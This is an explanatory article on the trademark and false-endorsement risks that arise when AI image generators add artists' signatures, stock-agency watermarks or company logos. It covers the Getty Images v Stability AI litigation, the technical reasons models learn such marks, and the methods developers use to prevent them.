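# Trademark and false-endorsement risks when AI image generators add signatures, watermarks or logos

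## Signatures, watermarks and logos as legal signs

AI image generators, which turn written prompts into pictures, occasionally add a mark belonging to a real person or firm that had nothing to do with the image, such as an illustrator's signature, a photo agency's watermark or a company's logo. Trademark law and some related areas of law exist to stop false signals of this kind, but they developed around traders who deliberately put names on goods. Because a generator can add a mark that nobody asked for, it is hard to say who has used the mark. The company that built the generator may itself have infringed, or it may only have supplied a tool that someone else can use to infringe.

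A fan sent Jason Seiler, an illustrator in Wheaton, Illinois, one such picture, a caricature in his style signed "Jason Seiler". Seiler had not drawn it, and the fan said it came from an AI app. *Wheaton illustrator says AI ripped off his unique style* (Knowles, 2025), a report for the television station ABC7 Chicago, named neither the app nor the person who typed the prompt. Joshua Sarnoff, a law professor whom Knowles interviewed, treated the missing names as the first obstacle, because Seiler cannot enforce any right without a defendant.

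The better-documented incidents involve Stable Diffusion, an image generator from the British company Stability AI. Some of its pictures had "Getty Images" or "iStock" written across them, often garbled. Stable Diffusion had learned from pictures collected from the web, including some from Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs and belongs to the same group as iStock. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice found no evidence that any user wanted these watermarks. Reddit users traded tips for getting rid of them, and one called them "quite annoying".

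### What a viewer learns from each sign

A viewer learns from a signature who made the picture, or thinks so. A stock watermark is more complicated. Getty places a translucent grey banner with its name over every picture on its website, prints the photographer's name underneath on still photographs, and supplies a clean copy only to customers who buy a licence. A viewer who knows this system can therefore tell from the watermark whom to pay for the picture and that the copy has not been paid for.

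Stability later argued that a watermark has this double purpose, spoiling the picture and identifying the owner for licensing, and that a user who throws away a spoiled picture is not looking at the watermark as a customer would. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short December ruling on who might appeal, the High Court judge found that the argument had no prospect of success. Stability had brought no evidence for it at trial and had not explained why a consumer could not respond to both purposes at once. Getty's evidence suggests that customers do respond to both. One of its witnesses described designers who put watermarked previews into mock-ups so that they can trace the source and buy the licence later.

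A logo identifies a business, and its position affects what it suggests about that business's role. A logo in the corner of a generated photograph suggests that the business produced the photograph, while one on a drinks can in the picture suggests that the business produced the can and perhaps paid for the scene.

Lawyers distinguish the mark, in which the owner has rights, from the sign, which is what appears on the image. In an ordinary trademark case, the offending sign looks much the same every time. A generator works partly by chance, so no two of its pictures match. In Getty's case, the High Court of Justice had to consider signs ranging from near-perfect lettering to what the judge called a mere "splodge". Clearer lettering strengthens the owner's case. Getty conceded that the watermark on one picture, an alien landscape, was too distorted to count as identical to its mark.

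An artist's signature can be a trademark, but signing pictures does not by itself make it one. The UK's Trade Marks Act 1994 lists personal names among the signs that a trader can register. The main US trademark statute, the Lanham Act, forbids registering a living person's signature without that person's written consent, which implies that signatures can be registered. The distinction between a trademark and a mere name is less settled for artists than for companies. For companies, the High Court of Justice took the distinction from a European case, *Céline*. A firm uses its name "in relation to goods or services" when it puts the name on goods it sells, but not when it uses the name only to identify itself. By analogy, Seiler's signature on a contract would only identify Seiler, while the same signature on prints for sale would indicate to buyers where the prints come from. No court has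 ruled on this in Seiler's case. An artist without a registration would also have to show that buyers recognise the signature as indicating the origin of the work. A well-known caricaturist might be able to show this, but an amateur painter probably could not.

### Who is involved

The developer is the company that trains and releases a generator. A developer that also runs the generator on its own computers for other people is a host as well. The user types the prompt. The publisher shows the finished image to the public or uses it in trade. The user and publisher are often the same person, but a magazine may print a picture without ever using the generator. The mark owner is whoever has rights in the name or logo.

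People could use Stable Diffusion in three ways. Technically skilled users could download the model, run it on their own machines and alter the code. Programmers could send prompts from their own software to Stability's computers. People without technical skills could use DreamStudio, a Stability website that, according to the company's founder, had more than 1.5 million users by October 2022. When Stability ran the model itself, it could filter the pictures before returning them.

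Stability helped to develop and pay for the first public versions, but CompVis, a university research group in Munich, published the downloadable files on its own pages. The High Court of Justice held that Stability was not directly liable for that release, although it was responsible for the same family of models where it had hosted them. If one model drew the same watermark for two people, Stability's liability would therefore depend on how each had accessed the model.

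### The kinds of claim

Trademark infringement is the most direct complaint. In the UK the owner must show, among other things, that the defendant used the sign in the course of trade and without consent. If the sign and the goods or services are identical to those in the registration, the court presumes that confusion is likely unless the defendant proves otherwise. If either is only similar, the owner must prove that confusion is likely. British judges assess this from the viewpoint of the average consumer, a notional buyer who is reasonably well informed and reasonably careful. In the US, owners of registered marks must also show that confusion is likely, as Judge Trina Thompson of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026).

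False endorsement is a false suggestion that a person or business made, approved or is connected with something. In the United States the usual route is a section of the Lanham Act on false designation of origin, which is open to people who have registered nothing, and so may suit an illustrator better than a claim for infringement of a registered mark. The nearest English claim is passing off, in which a trader presents its own goods as another's. (Reverse passing off is the opposite wrong: presenting another's goods as one's own.)

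Dilution is the weakening of a well-known mark's distinctiveness or reputation, and the owner can sue over it even if nobody is confused. The mark must be famous, and American courts ask whether it is a "household name". Getty tried to meet that test by pleading 2.8 billion searches a year on its website and customers in more than 200 countries, figures that hardly any working artist could match.

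A person's rights in their name do not depend on the name being a trademark. Many American states let people object when someone uses their name commercially without permission. English law has no general right of that kind, but it lets a person sue over a false attribution of authorship. A forged signature may support that claim and several others.

The distinction between direct infringement and secondary liability applies to all these claims. Suppose a stallholder prints a famous sports logo on plain T-shirts and sells them at a market. The stallholder infringes directly. The market's owner has sold no shirts, but may be secondarily liable for helping if they know about the shirts and keep renting out the stall. The shop that sold the stallholder an ordinary printing press, without knowing the plan, is normally not liable. An image generator differs from a printing press because it can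 add a logo the user didn't ask for, which weakens the case for treating developers like the shop, as they would like courts to do.

### Why these are not copyright claims

Copyright protects a work, such as a photograph or drawing, against copying. The claims above protect a name or mark against misleading or damaging use, so they can apply to an image that carries somebody's mark but copies no picture. When Sarnoff and Knowles discussed Seiler's case, they considered only copyright. The difficulty was finding an original that had been copied, because Seiler had never drawn the person in the caricature and it is doubtful that an artist can own a style. Sarnoff also thought the AI company would be hard to sue successfully, since it could plead fair use, a copyright defence. But a complaint about a forged signature does not require an earlier drawing for comparison, and a defence to copying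 does not answer it.

The English judgment also treats copyright and trademark separately. Getty first claimed that some of Stable Diffusion's pictures copied its photographs, but dropped that claim before the end of the trial, after Stability had blocked the prompts in question. The judge could then describe the models as producing "novel content in the United Kingdom against which Getty Images have no claim", while holding that some of that content infringed Getty's trademarks. Conversely, a generator that reproduced a photograph exactly but left off the watermark would raise a copyright problem but ordinarily no trademark one.

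The High Court of Justice uses "secondary infringement" to mean a copyright claim about importing an unlawful copy into the UK and dealing in it. The term is easily confused with secondary liability for someone else's use of a trademark, which is unrelated.

### The two Getty cases

In the English case, five Getty companies and a photographer's firm sued Stability AI Limited in January 2023. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith tried the case in June 2025 and gave judgment on 4 November 2025. Getty won part of its trademark claim, over iStock watermarks produced by the first versions of Stable Diffusion when Stability hosted them, and over Getty Images watermarks produced by version 2. The judge held that Stability had itself used the signs, but called her findings "both historic and extremely limited in scope". They rested on three example pictures, and she found no evidence that anyone in the UK had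 encountered a watermark in ordinary use of the later models. She dismissed the claim for damage to the marks' reputation and distinctiveness, did not decide passing off, and rejected the remaining copyright claim, that the model was itself an "infringing copy". In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on copyright but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks (Popple and Acton, 2026). By then Stability had retired the models concerned and given a voluntary undertaking. *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* (Fairhurst, 2026) pointed out that Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly, but there is no public sign that it did. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, published in the week of the November 2026 hearing, describes an appeal about copyright. No judgment from that hearing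 appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the trademark findings stand.

The American case is at a much earlier stage. Getty Images (US), Inc. first sued in Delaware in February 2023, then withdrew in August 2025 and filed again the same day in the Northern District of California, against three Stability companies. On 23 April 2026 Judge Thompson ruled on Stability's motion to dismiss six of the seven claims. On such a motion, an American court takes the facts in the complaint as true and decides only whether they could amount to a plausible claim. The judge let the claims of trademark infringement, false designation of origin, dilution and unfair competition go forward. She dismissed one claim, under a statute on false copyright information, and gave Getty until 7 May to plead it again. Bloomberg Law's *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026)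 lists copyright infringement among the claims she found sufficient, but Stability's motion had not challenged that claim. The list of coverage in Law360's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd. et al* showed nothing later than the April ruling when it was last captured, in June 2026. The ruling helps show which legal theories can survive a motion to dismiss, but it doesn't establish any facts, since the judge had no evidence about who saw the watermarks or how they understood them.

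## Why generators draw marks, and how developers prevent it

Stable Diffusion, like many image generators, is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At the English trial between Getty and Stability, both sides' technical experts agreed that the watermarks appeared because many of the training pictures carried them.

### From captioned pictures to a new one

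The developers trained every version of Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion images on the web. Each entry contains an image's address and a caption, which is the hidden description that the website attached to the image. The list contains no pictures, so the developers had to download them. A separate network, the autoencoder, then compressed each picture into a smaller grid of numbers to save memory and computing time.

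Training is an exercise in guessing. Software adds a random amount of noise to a compressed picture, and the network estimates that noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. In symbols, the developers look for weights $\theta$ that make

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\right]$$

as small as possible. Here $\epsilon$ is the noise, $z_t$ is the noisy picture, $t$ is the amount of noise, $c$ is the caption and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network gets from its input to its estimate. They begin as random values. After each small batch of pictures, the training software shifts them slightly in whichever direction would have reduced the error on that batch. A single picture has little influence, because the others in its batch pull the weights in other directions. When many pictures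 share a pattern, their pulls add up.

To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise, uses the prompt to estimate the noise, removes some of it and repeats. It does not access the training pictures at this stage, and the weights are far too small to contain them all. Professor Brox, Stability's expert, told the High Court of Justice that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded. The weights of the first versions take up 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 1/64,000 of that size. They hold a statistical record of which visual patterns tend to accompany which words.

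### How "vector art" brought up iStock

A watermark is one such pattern. A network that minimises squared error makes its best estimate by averaging all the training pictures that fit both the caption and whatever is visible through the noise. Suppose that half of the pictures captioned "vector art" have "iStock" written across them. At the first step, when the image is almost all noise, the estimate includes a faint banner. If a trace of the banner happens to remain after that step, the training pictures with banners now fit best, so the banner is stronger in the next estimate. A well-trained generator would end up drawing the banner on about half of its "vector art" pictures, which would meet its developers' goal of matching the training pictures.

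iStock previews probably made up a large share of pictures captioned "vector art", though nobody has published the figure. iStock's watermarked previews include vector files, a format common in illustration. Five days after the public release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, a Reddit user asked for "vector art" of a factory with carbon-capture equipment. One of the four resulting pictures had a clear iStock watermark, and another had what looked like one. In September, someone warned Stability's founder through Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that the phrase would "very frequently" produce a repeated iStock watermark.

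The phrase "news photo" could bring up the watermark of Getty Images, iStock's parent brand, whose website is full of captioned news pictures. Getty's legal team got "Getty Images" watermarks from Stable Diffusion versions 1.2 to 1.4 with prompts such as "Obama, news photo", and an "iStock" watermark with "vector art spaceship". Stability trained version 2 from scratch, with a new selection of pictures and a different text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. "News photo" still produced Getty's name in version 2, but the legal team got no iStock watermark with any prompt. Because the pictures and the encoder changed together, it is unclear from this comparison which change made the difference.

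Users did not need a trigger phrase to get a watermark, either. One user of version 2.1 got a Getty watermark with the prompt "Photo of two girls hugging", and another found a grey stamp on half of the pictures for a prompt about a Japanese temple garden. The experts agreed that any kind of prompt could produce a watermark, although some do so often and others are unlikely to.

### Memorising a watermark

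Engineers call it memorisation when a model reproduces all or part of a training picture instead of drawing something new. Memorisation often accompanies overfitting, in which a network does well on its training pictures but badly on others. Overfitting happens when a network trains for too long or on pictures with too little variety. A network can also use most of its weights for general patterns and a few to memorise individual pictures.

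The experts thought duplication was the main cause. They cited a 2023 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, which found memorised pictures that had between 200 and 3,000 copies in the training data. To learn a watermark on its own, a network needs many different photographs, with different captions, that share the watermark. Thousands of copies of one watermarked photograph would lead it to memorise the whole photograph. A Getty watermark across an invented scene is therefore good evidence that the developer trained on many Getty previews, but it does not suggest that the scene copies any of them.

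Each generated watermark comes out different because the generator draws it afresh from new random noise, along with the rest of the picture, rather than pasting in a stored copy. The originals vary too, because the photograph shows through Getty's banner and the photographer's name changes from one picture to the next. Early generators were also bad at lettering of any kind, which developers have since worked hard to fix. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a separate stage of training for accurate text in Qwen-Image, a Chinese generator. If a current model has learned a watermark or a logo, it is therefore more likely to spell the name correctly than an early one was.

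### Scribbles, stamps and logos

Generated paintings often have a scribble in the corner that looks like a signature but spells no name. The same averaging probably explains this. Painters tend to sign in a corner, so the training pictures often have something dark and wiry there, but its shape varies because every painter signs differently. Such a scribble belongs to nobody and would not ordinarily give anyone a claim. Naming an artist in the prompt makes that artist's signature more likely to appear, because it narrows the relevant pictures to those with one signature. That may be how Jason Seiler's name got onto the caricature, though the user may have asked for it.

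Ordinary software adds a provider's own logo after the generator has finished, pasting the same pixels into a corner every time. The generator hasn't learned this logo, which truthfully identifies the service that made the picture. Some developers use a hidden mark instead. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes a method that retrains the last part of the generator so that every picture contains the same invisible 48-bit code. Software can then recognise 99% of the generated pictures, and it mistakes about one in a billion real pictures for generated ones.

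Generators can also draw a brand's logo because it often appears on the subject. Most running shoes in photographs have a maker's logo on the side, so generators learn to associate the logo with the words "running shoes". *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (Malarz, Manjak and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily five generators draw brands. The researchers wrote 1,759 prompts, with help from a language model, for 12 brands including Emirates and McDonald's. For each brand, about 50 prompts name it and up to 100 more only hint at it, as "German car" hints at BMW. A second AI model then assigned each picture to one of the 12 brands or to none. The Brand Presence Score is the share of pictures it assigned to the intended brand.

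| Brand | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puma | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Nike | 0.65 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Apple | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Emirates | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Audi | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Average of all 12 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The newer, sharper models on the right score higher on average, and Malarz and colleagues conclude that the problem is getting worse. Most of the rise comes from sportswear, Apple and McDonald's. Audi's scores hardly change, and Emirates was already near the top in the oldest model. The scores also overstate how often an ordinary user would meet a logo, because the researchers discarded prompts whose trial pictures showed no recognisable brand. Part of the rise may be only because the second model recognises sharp logos more easily than smudged ones.

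A brand may still be recognisable after its logo is removed. The researchers digitally painted out the round BMW badge on 99 generated pictures of cars, and the second model still identified every car as a BMW, from features such as the double grille. Lawyers call a product's recognisable look its trade dress, and it can have its own legal protection.

### Filtering the training pictures

The most direct way to prevent watermarks is to leave watermarked pictures out of the training data. There is no sign that anyone did this for Stable Diffusion 1.1. For version 1.2, the developers kept only pictures that a classifier had rated less than 50% likely to carry a watermark, but the model still drew watermarks. Professor Brox testified that engineers "still cannot build filters that are 100% correct".

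Stability's internal messages, disclosed at the trial, show a more determined effort before the release of SDXL in mid-2023. In February, the team was training on data in which about half of the pictures had watermarks. One engineer wrote that the model still drew them when it trained "w/o watermark conditioning", which presumably meant labelling the watermarked training pictures so that users could later generate pictures without watermarks. In March, an employee doubted that it was wise to launch a model that produced Getty watermarks. Colleagues were already "dewatermarking" the data. One wrote that they had removed Getty's own pictures, but that other people had copied Getty pictures to Pinterest, so blocking a single website was not enough. On 10 March, a tester reported a watermark on every other picture from one trial version and none from its successor. Another kept seeing watermarks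 and furniture that nobody had asked for. A colleague suspected that the furniture was related to the "watermark killer", which the judge took to be a filter or something similar.

The effort seems to have worked. Getty's legal team tried 2,600 times to get a watermark out of SDXL and version 1.6, a later model, and failed. Separate experiments for the copyright claim produced four watermarks, one on a picture of the actor Donald Glover and three on pictures of a stadium in Brisbane. All four prompts were captions from Getty's website or close to them, and one ended with the words "Getty Images stock photo". The High Court of Justice had to infer that Stability's filter had been good enough to keep watermarks out of ordinary use, because it never learned how many watermarked pictures the filter had missed. The inference still suggests that a developer can largely control this kind of mark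 through its choice of data. Getty used this point to argue that Stability was responsible for the watermarks.

Filtering for watermarks has since become routine. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) explains that watermarked pictures can introduce unwanted artefacts into a model's output. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) reports removing pictures with "conspicuous" watermarks. How much gets through depends on the cut-off a developer chooses. For MONET, an open collection of training pictures, the developers used a detector to score each picture between 0 and 1, and removed everything above 0.34. This excluded 2.70 million pictures, and a second detector caught another 0.66 million, according to *MONET* (2026). The sample pictures just above the cut-off had subtle marks, such as a single watermark in the bottom right-hand corner, which a looser cut-off would have let through. The cut-off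 looks stricter than the 50% for version 1.2, although scores from different detectors are not strictly comparable.

Developers also remove duplicate pictures from the training data. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the aim as training on varied pictures instead of memorising copies. This helps prevent models from memorising whole photographs, but it does little to stop them reproducing a banner that appears on many different photographs.

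Strict filtering can easily remove pictures that a model needs to learn lettering. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an early comparison between a broad set of training pictures and a version that the developers had filtered further, including by shape and brightness. The filters kept 513 million of 1.18 billion records. The model's score on a test of rendering text fell from 0.52 to 0.12, and the developers dropped the extra filtering. The comparison used a small early model and did not involve watermark filters, but a crude filter for overlaid text could have the same effect.

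Developers can avoid this by treating watermarks differently from other text. *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) describes separate detectors for watermarks, logos, subtitles and overlaid text, which let the developers separate pictures dominated by watermarks from those that are merely rich in text. Developers can also write better captions. Mage-Flow's developers filtered out watermarked pictures and had a captioning model turn the visible words in the remaining text-rich pictures into instructions for drawing them (*Mage-Flow*, 2026). If the caption of a street scene includes the words on a shop sign, the network can connect the lettering with a request for it, instead of learning to add shop names to street scenes without being asked.

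Logos on objects are much harder to filter out than watermarks. A watermark lies on top of a picture, and removing it takes little from the training data. A developer would have to discard a large share of the pictures of streets, sport and supermarkets to avoid every logo. Filtering apparently kept Getty watermarks out of SDXL's ordinary output, yet SDXL scored higher for brands than Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the tests by Malarz and colleagues.

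### Blocking and rewriting prompts

A developer can also block prompts. Stability blocked those behind Getty's abandoned copyright claim, and a list of forbidden brand names would work the same way. Such a list would not stop marks that appear when the prompt names no brand. For example, the prompt "vector art" produced iStock marks without mentioning iStock, and a developer could hardly block that phrase.

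Users can try to keep marks out themselves with a negative prompt, which lists things the picture should not contain. One Reddit user found that adding "watermark" or "text" usually worked, while another still got "awful lots" of watermarks. The technique does little to prevent logos. When Malarz and colleagues tried it on FLUX.1-dev, the share of pictures with a recognisable brand fell only from 74.7% to 73.2%.

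*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) tested how often developers' safeguards refuse a request. In March 2026 the researchers, who work for Sony, tried 14 generators, including Google's Nano Banana and Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1. They used 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Some prompts named the subject, while others only described it, for example calling Apple's logo a "stylized fruit with a bite taken out". An AI model then judged whether each picture contained something recognisable. On average, it found recognisable content for about half of the prompts with names and a little over a quarter of those without.

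The safeguards blocked logos least often. The three strictest generators, two from Amazon and one from Runway, refused only 1–2% of the logo prompts, compared with roughly 30–70% in the other categories. OpenAI's older DALL·E 3 was the exception and refused 24%. Hoag and colleagues could not inspect the safeguards, so the reason is unknown. Developers may worry less about logos because they have many lawful uses, such as the owner's advertising. The figures are approximate, since the AI judge was right in only 68% of cases on a separate set of test images. Even the prompts that used descriptions were in effect requests for a particular logo, so the figures show that current generators can draw logos and seldom refuse to, but not how often they add one unasked.

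Rewriting a prompt is less restrictive than refusing it. *DOGS* (Zou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for designing new logos with a generator. The system keeps only the design terms in a user's request, such as the subject, layout and colours, using a fixed vocabulary drawn from 61,263 real logos. It drops brand names because they are not in the vocabulary, then fills in the choices the user left open. During training, the system's reward was higher for recognisable, attractive designs and lower for designs that resembled one of the real logos.

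To test for leakage, the researchers took 100 brands that they had kept out of training and wrote three prompts for each. One named the brand, another described the company without naming it, and the last gave only visual cues. They measured leakage as

$$\Delta = \text{similarity to the brand's logo} - \text{similarity to another brand's logo}$$

where an image-comparison model supplied the similarities and the other brand was a random choice. A generic logo resembles both about equally and scores close to zero.

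| Prompt | SDXL-Lightning, raw prompt | SDXL-Lightning, DOGS | FLUX.1-schnell, raw prompt | FLUX.1-schnell, DOGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the brand | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Describes the company | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Gives visual cues | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The large improvement in the top row is unsurprising because the system deletes the brand's name. That deletion seems to be the essential step, since leakage stayed at 0.12 and 0.18 when the researchers instead asked Llama, a general-purpose language model, to improve the prompts. The second row is closer to the problem of unprompted marks. Its raw prompts leaked much less, so the system had less to remove. Zou and colleagues describe the remaining leakage as far below any infringement threshold, but no court has set such a threshold. Judges consider how a buyer would understand the sign, and a picture with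 low overall similarity could still contain a legible brand name.

### Removing a brand from a trained model

If a mark has already got into the weights, a developer can try to train it out again, a technique known as unlearning or concept erasure. Malarz and colleagues compared a range of methods, most of which alter the trained model, on three generators. Success meant removing the brand while leaving the rest of the picture as it was, and they combined the two aims in one score:

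$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - B)$$

$S$ is the similarity between the pictures before and after, and $B$ is the share of pictures in which the second AI model still recognised the brand. No method scored above 67%. The best result came from UCE on SDXL, which reduced $B$ from 54% to 32% with an $S$ of 66%. Other methods removed the brand by ruining the picture, including one that reduced both $B$ and $S$ to zero on SDXL.

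The formula gives that ruined output a generous score of 50%. An unaltered picture presumably has a similarity of 100%, so SDXL would have scored about 73% if the researchers had left it alone, more than any of the methods achieved. The same holds for the other two generators. The combined score is therefore a poor guide for choosing a method, but the separate figures support the researchers' view that nobody can yet remove a brand cleanly. The methods would also be hard to scale, because the researchers trained a separate copy of the model for each brand, whereas a developer would need a single model with thousands of brands removed.

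### Checking the finished picture

As a last check before the user sees a picture, the host can run a detector over it and, if a mark is found, withhold the picture or generate another from fresh noise. This is the only kind of prevention that deals with the mark actually drawn, so it can work whatever caused the mark, even if the user's prompt contained no suspicious words.

Its weakness is the detector. The model that Malarz and colleagues used as a judge was right about 91% of the time, but it reported a brand in 21% of the pictures that had none, so a host that relied on it would hold back about one in five harmless pictures. A more conventional detector, which the researchers trained on 4,800 labelled images, had a lower false-alarm rate of 14%, but its overall accuracy was only 54%. Both had to detect only 12 brands. Checking for a single stock agency's name should be easier, although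 a detector that looked for exact spelling would miss garbled watermarks.

Checks on prompts and finished images run on the host's computers and are not included when someone downloads the model. The three downloadable generators that Hoag and colleagues ran on their own machines refused no requests. Someone who runs a model at home may therefore get any marks it learned to draw in training, and the developer's main chance to prevent this is before release.

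## Direct infringement: does the developer or the user use the mark?

To infringe a trademark directly, a defendant must itself have used the mark. In the English case, Stability argued that any use of Getty's marks was by the users who typed the prompts. The judge disagreed, mainly because Stability, unlike its users, could choose which pictures its models were trained on.

### What counts as use in the UK

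Every UK claim for trademark infringement requires use in the course of trade without the owner's consent, whether the sign is identical to the mark or only similar. The High Court of Justice's test for identical signs also requires that the use take place in the UK and be liable to affect one of the mark's functions, especially its function of showing buyers where goods come from.

The Trade Marks Act 1994 gives examples of use, such as attaching a sign to goods, offering goods or services under it and putting it in advertisements. In a dispute between two shopkeepers, it is usually obvious who did these things. Online, several businesses may be involved in one sale, so the courts have developed further tests to decide which of them used the sign.

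The use must be commercial, meaning it is part of a business activity aimed at economic advantage. Someone who generates a picture for their own bedroom wall is not trading, even if the picture has a logo on it. The sign must also appear in the defendant's own commercial communication. A business can therefore let its clients use signs without using them itself. A related condition is that customers would take the sign as information about where the goods come from.

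For AI developers, the most important requirement for use is "active behaviour" and "direct or indirect control" of the act that amounts to use. Control matters because a trademark owner has the right to make others stop using the mark, and only someone who controls the use can stop it.

### The platform cases

These tests come largely from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose pre-2021 decisions still generally bind the High Court. Stability relied on several in which the court held that an online business was not using a mark.

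In *Google France*, advertisers bid on brand names so that their advertisements would appear when people searched for those names. The CJEU held that an advertiser might be using the brand, but that Google was not, although it stored the names and displayed the advertisements. A company does not use a sign merely by creating the technical conditions for someone else to use it, even if it charges for doing so. In *L'Oréal v eBay*, the CJEU similarly held that the sellers on an online marketplace, rather than its operator, use the marks that appear in their listings.

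The defendant in *Daimler* was a garage that had once been an authorised Mercedes-Benz dealer. When the arrangement ended, the garage tried to remove the online advertisements that described it as a dealer, but some stayed up. The CJEU held that the garage was no longer using the mark and was not responsible for a publisher that ignored its instructions or for other website operators that acted on their own initiative.

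In *Coty v Amazon* (2020), Amazon had stored bottles of Davidoff perfume for an outside seller without knowing that they infringed the trademark. The CJEU held that a warehouse keeper uses the mark only if it is itself trying to sell the goods or put them on the market. Amazon did not use the mark, because it was only storing the bottles for the seller.

A later CJEU case, *Christian Louboutin v Amazon Europe Core Sàrl* (2022), was less favourable to platforms. The shoe designer Christian Louboutin, who has a registered trademark for a red sole on high-heeled shoes, sued Amazon over red-soled shoes that other sellers had advertised on its websites. Amazon again argued that it had only created the technical conditions for the sellers' use of the mark. Unlike eBay, Amazon also sold its own goods. It displayed its advertisements together with the sellers', and it could store and ship the sellers'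 goods.

Advocate General Szpunar, the CJEU's independent adviser on the case, thought that Amazon was not directly liable (CJEU, *Advocate General's Opinion C-148/21 and C-184/21*, 2022). But the judges held that a marketplace may itself be using a sign if a reasonably observant visitor would link the sign with the marketplace's own services (IPPT, *Online sales website itself uses a trade mark*, 2023). A visitor could make that link by thinking that Amazon was selling the shoes in its own name. National courts therefore have to consider, among other things, whether visitors can easily tell the operator's offers from those of other sellers (Mishcon de Reya, *CJEU clears the way*).

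The CJEU decided *Louboutin* after Brexit, so English courts may take account of it but need not follow it. The judge in Getty's case did not mention it when she compared Stability with the platforms. *Louboutin* would probably have helped Getty, because DreamStudio, Stability's website for the general public, had no outside sellers that a visitor could associate with the pictures. Every picture appeared on a page with Stability's branding and came from a model that Stability provided.

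English law had also begun to hold platforms responsible. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) groups the Getty judgment with an earlier case involving the watchmaker Swatch, in which independent developers had made apps that gave Samsung's smartwatches the look of well-known watches. The Court of Appeal held that Samsung had itself used the marks by offering the apps in its store. The judge in Getty's case took her summary of the "technical conditions" rule from that decision.

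### Stability's argument and the judge's answers

Stability's argument came down to four steps:

1. Users write the prompts, so users control the pictures.
2. The terms of use make users responsible for what they generate, and users understand this.
3. The model is therefore a tool in the user's hands.
4. A company that supplies a tool only creates the technical conditions for somebody else's use, as Google and eBay did.

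Stability's barrister first told the High Court of Justice that the user was completely in control of the model. When the judge questioned this, he accepted that it was an overstatement and that control was "nuanced". The judge relied heavily on the evidence of Getty's technical expert, Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Farid agreed that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control, but said that the user has no control over the training pictures. If a developer had never trained a model on pictures of dogs, no prompt would get the user a picture of one.

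Farid compared Stable Diffusion with Adobe Photoshop. A person painting in Photoshop has complete control because they place every pixel, while a person using Stable Diffusion writes a prompt, pushes a button, and then loses control over what comes out. The comparison is fair for the traditional software Stability had in mind when it called its model a tool, but it fits Photoshop slightly less well now that Photoshop has generative features.

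When Stability ran the model on its own computers, it also made decisions after the user submitted a prompt. One of its witnesses described software that checked each prompt and each finished picture, could withhold a picture and return an error message, and rewrote prompts that contained celebrities' names. Users paid for this service. A company that inspects each picture before delivering it has more control over the picture than Google had over a keyword.

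Stability had also argued, for a different purpose, that no relevant consumer would want a watermark, since it spoils the picture. Getty agreed, and the judge used the point against Stability. If users neither want a watermark nor ask for one, it is hard to see how they can control when it appears. In her view, only Stability had any meaningful control over the watermarks.

The terms of use did not help Stability. The judge found that DreamStudio users would at least skim them, while many people who downloaded the model would not read its licence. But even reading every word would not have given a user any control over the watermarks. The terms could allocate responsibility between Stability and its users, but Getty had never agreed to them.

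Stability tried to support its point about responsibility by citing what Getty's own barrister had told the Court of Appeal earlier in the litigation: that users who prompt a model for images of child abuse commit the offence themselves, and that Getty was not accusing Stability of it. Stability asked why the same should not apply to a harmless prompt that happened to produce a watermark. The judge thought the difference was obvious, because users get abuse images by asking for them, whereas a watermark can appear without being requested.

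Stability made a similar argument about "news photo", one of the phrases that produced Getty's name. It said a user who asked for a news photo was going beyond what Stability offered, because the documents published with the model described true representations of people and events as outside its intended scope. The judge replied that use outside the intended scope is not misuse. People who understood the restriction would still attribute the watermark to how the model had been trained, which they had no part in.

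The judge accepted the description of the model as a tool but called it incomplete. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion gets its main function from patterns in its training data. Its engineers do not directly control everything it does, but they indirectly control a large part of it by choosing the data. Getty's barrister asked Professor Brox, Stability's own expert, whether the watermarks appeared because Stability had failed to remove Getty's watermarked pictures. He replied, "Yes; that is my guess."

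The judge therefore held that Stability had done more than create technical conditions, and that the platform cases did not apply. She did not explain the distinction at length, but one clear difference is that no outsider chose an unprompted watermark. In each of the decisions on which Stability relied, an independent person had chosen to use the sign or keep it in use. An advertiser picked the keyword, a seller listed the perfume, and a website left up the old Mercedes advertisement.

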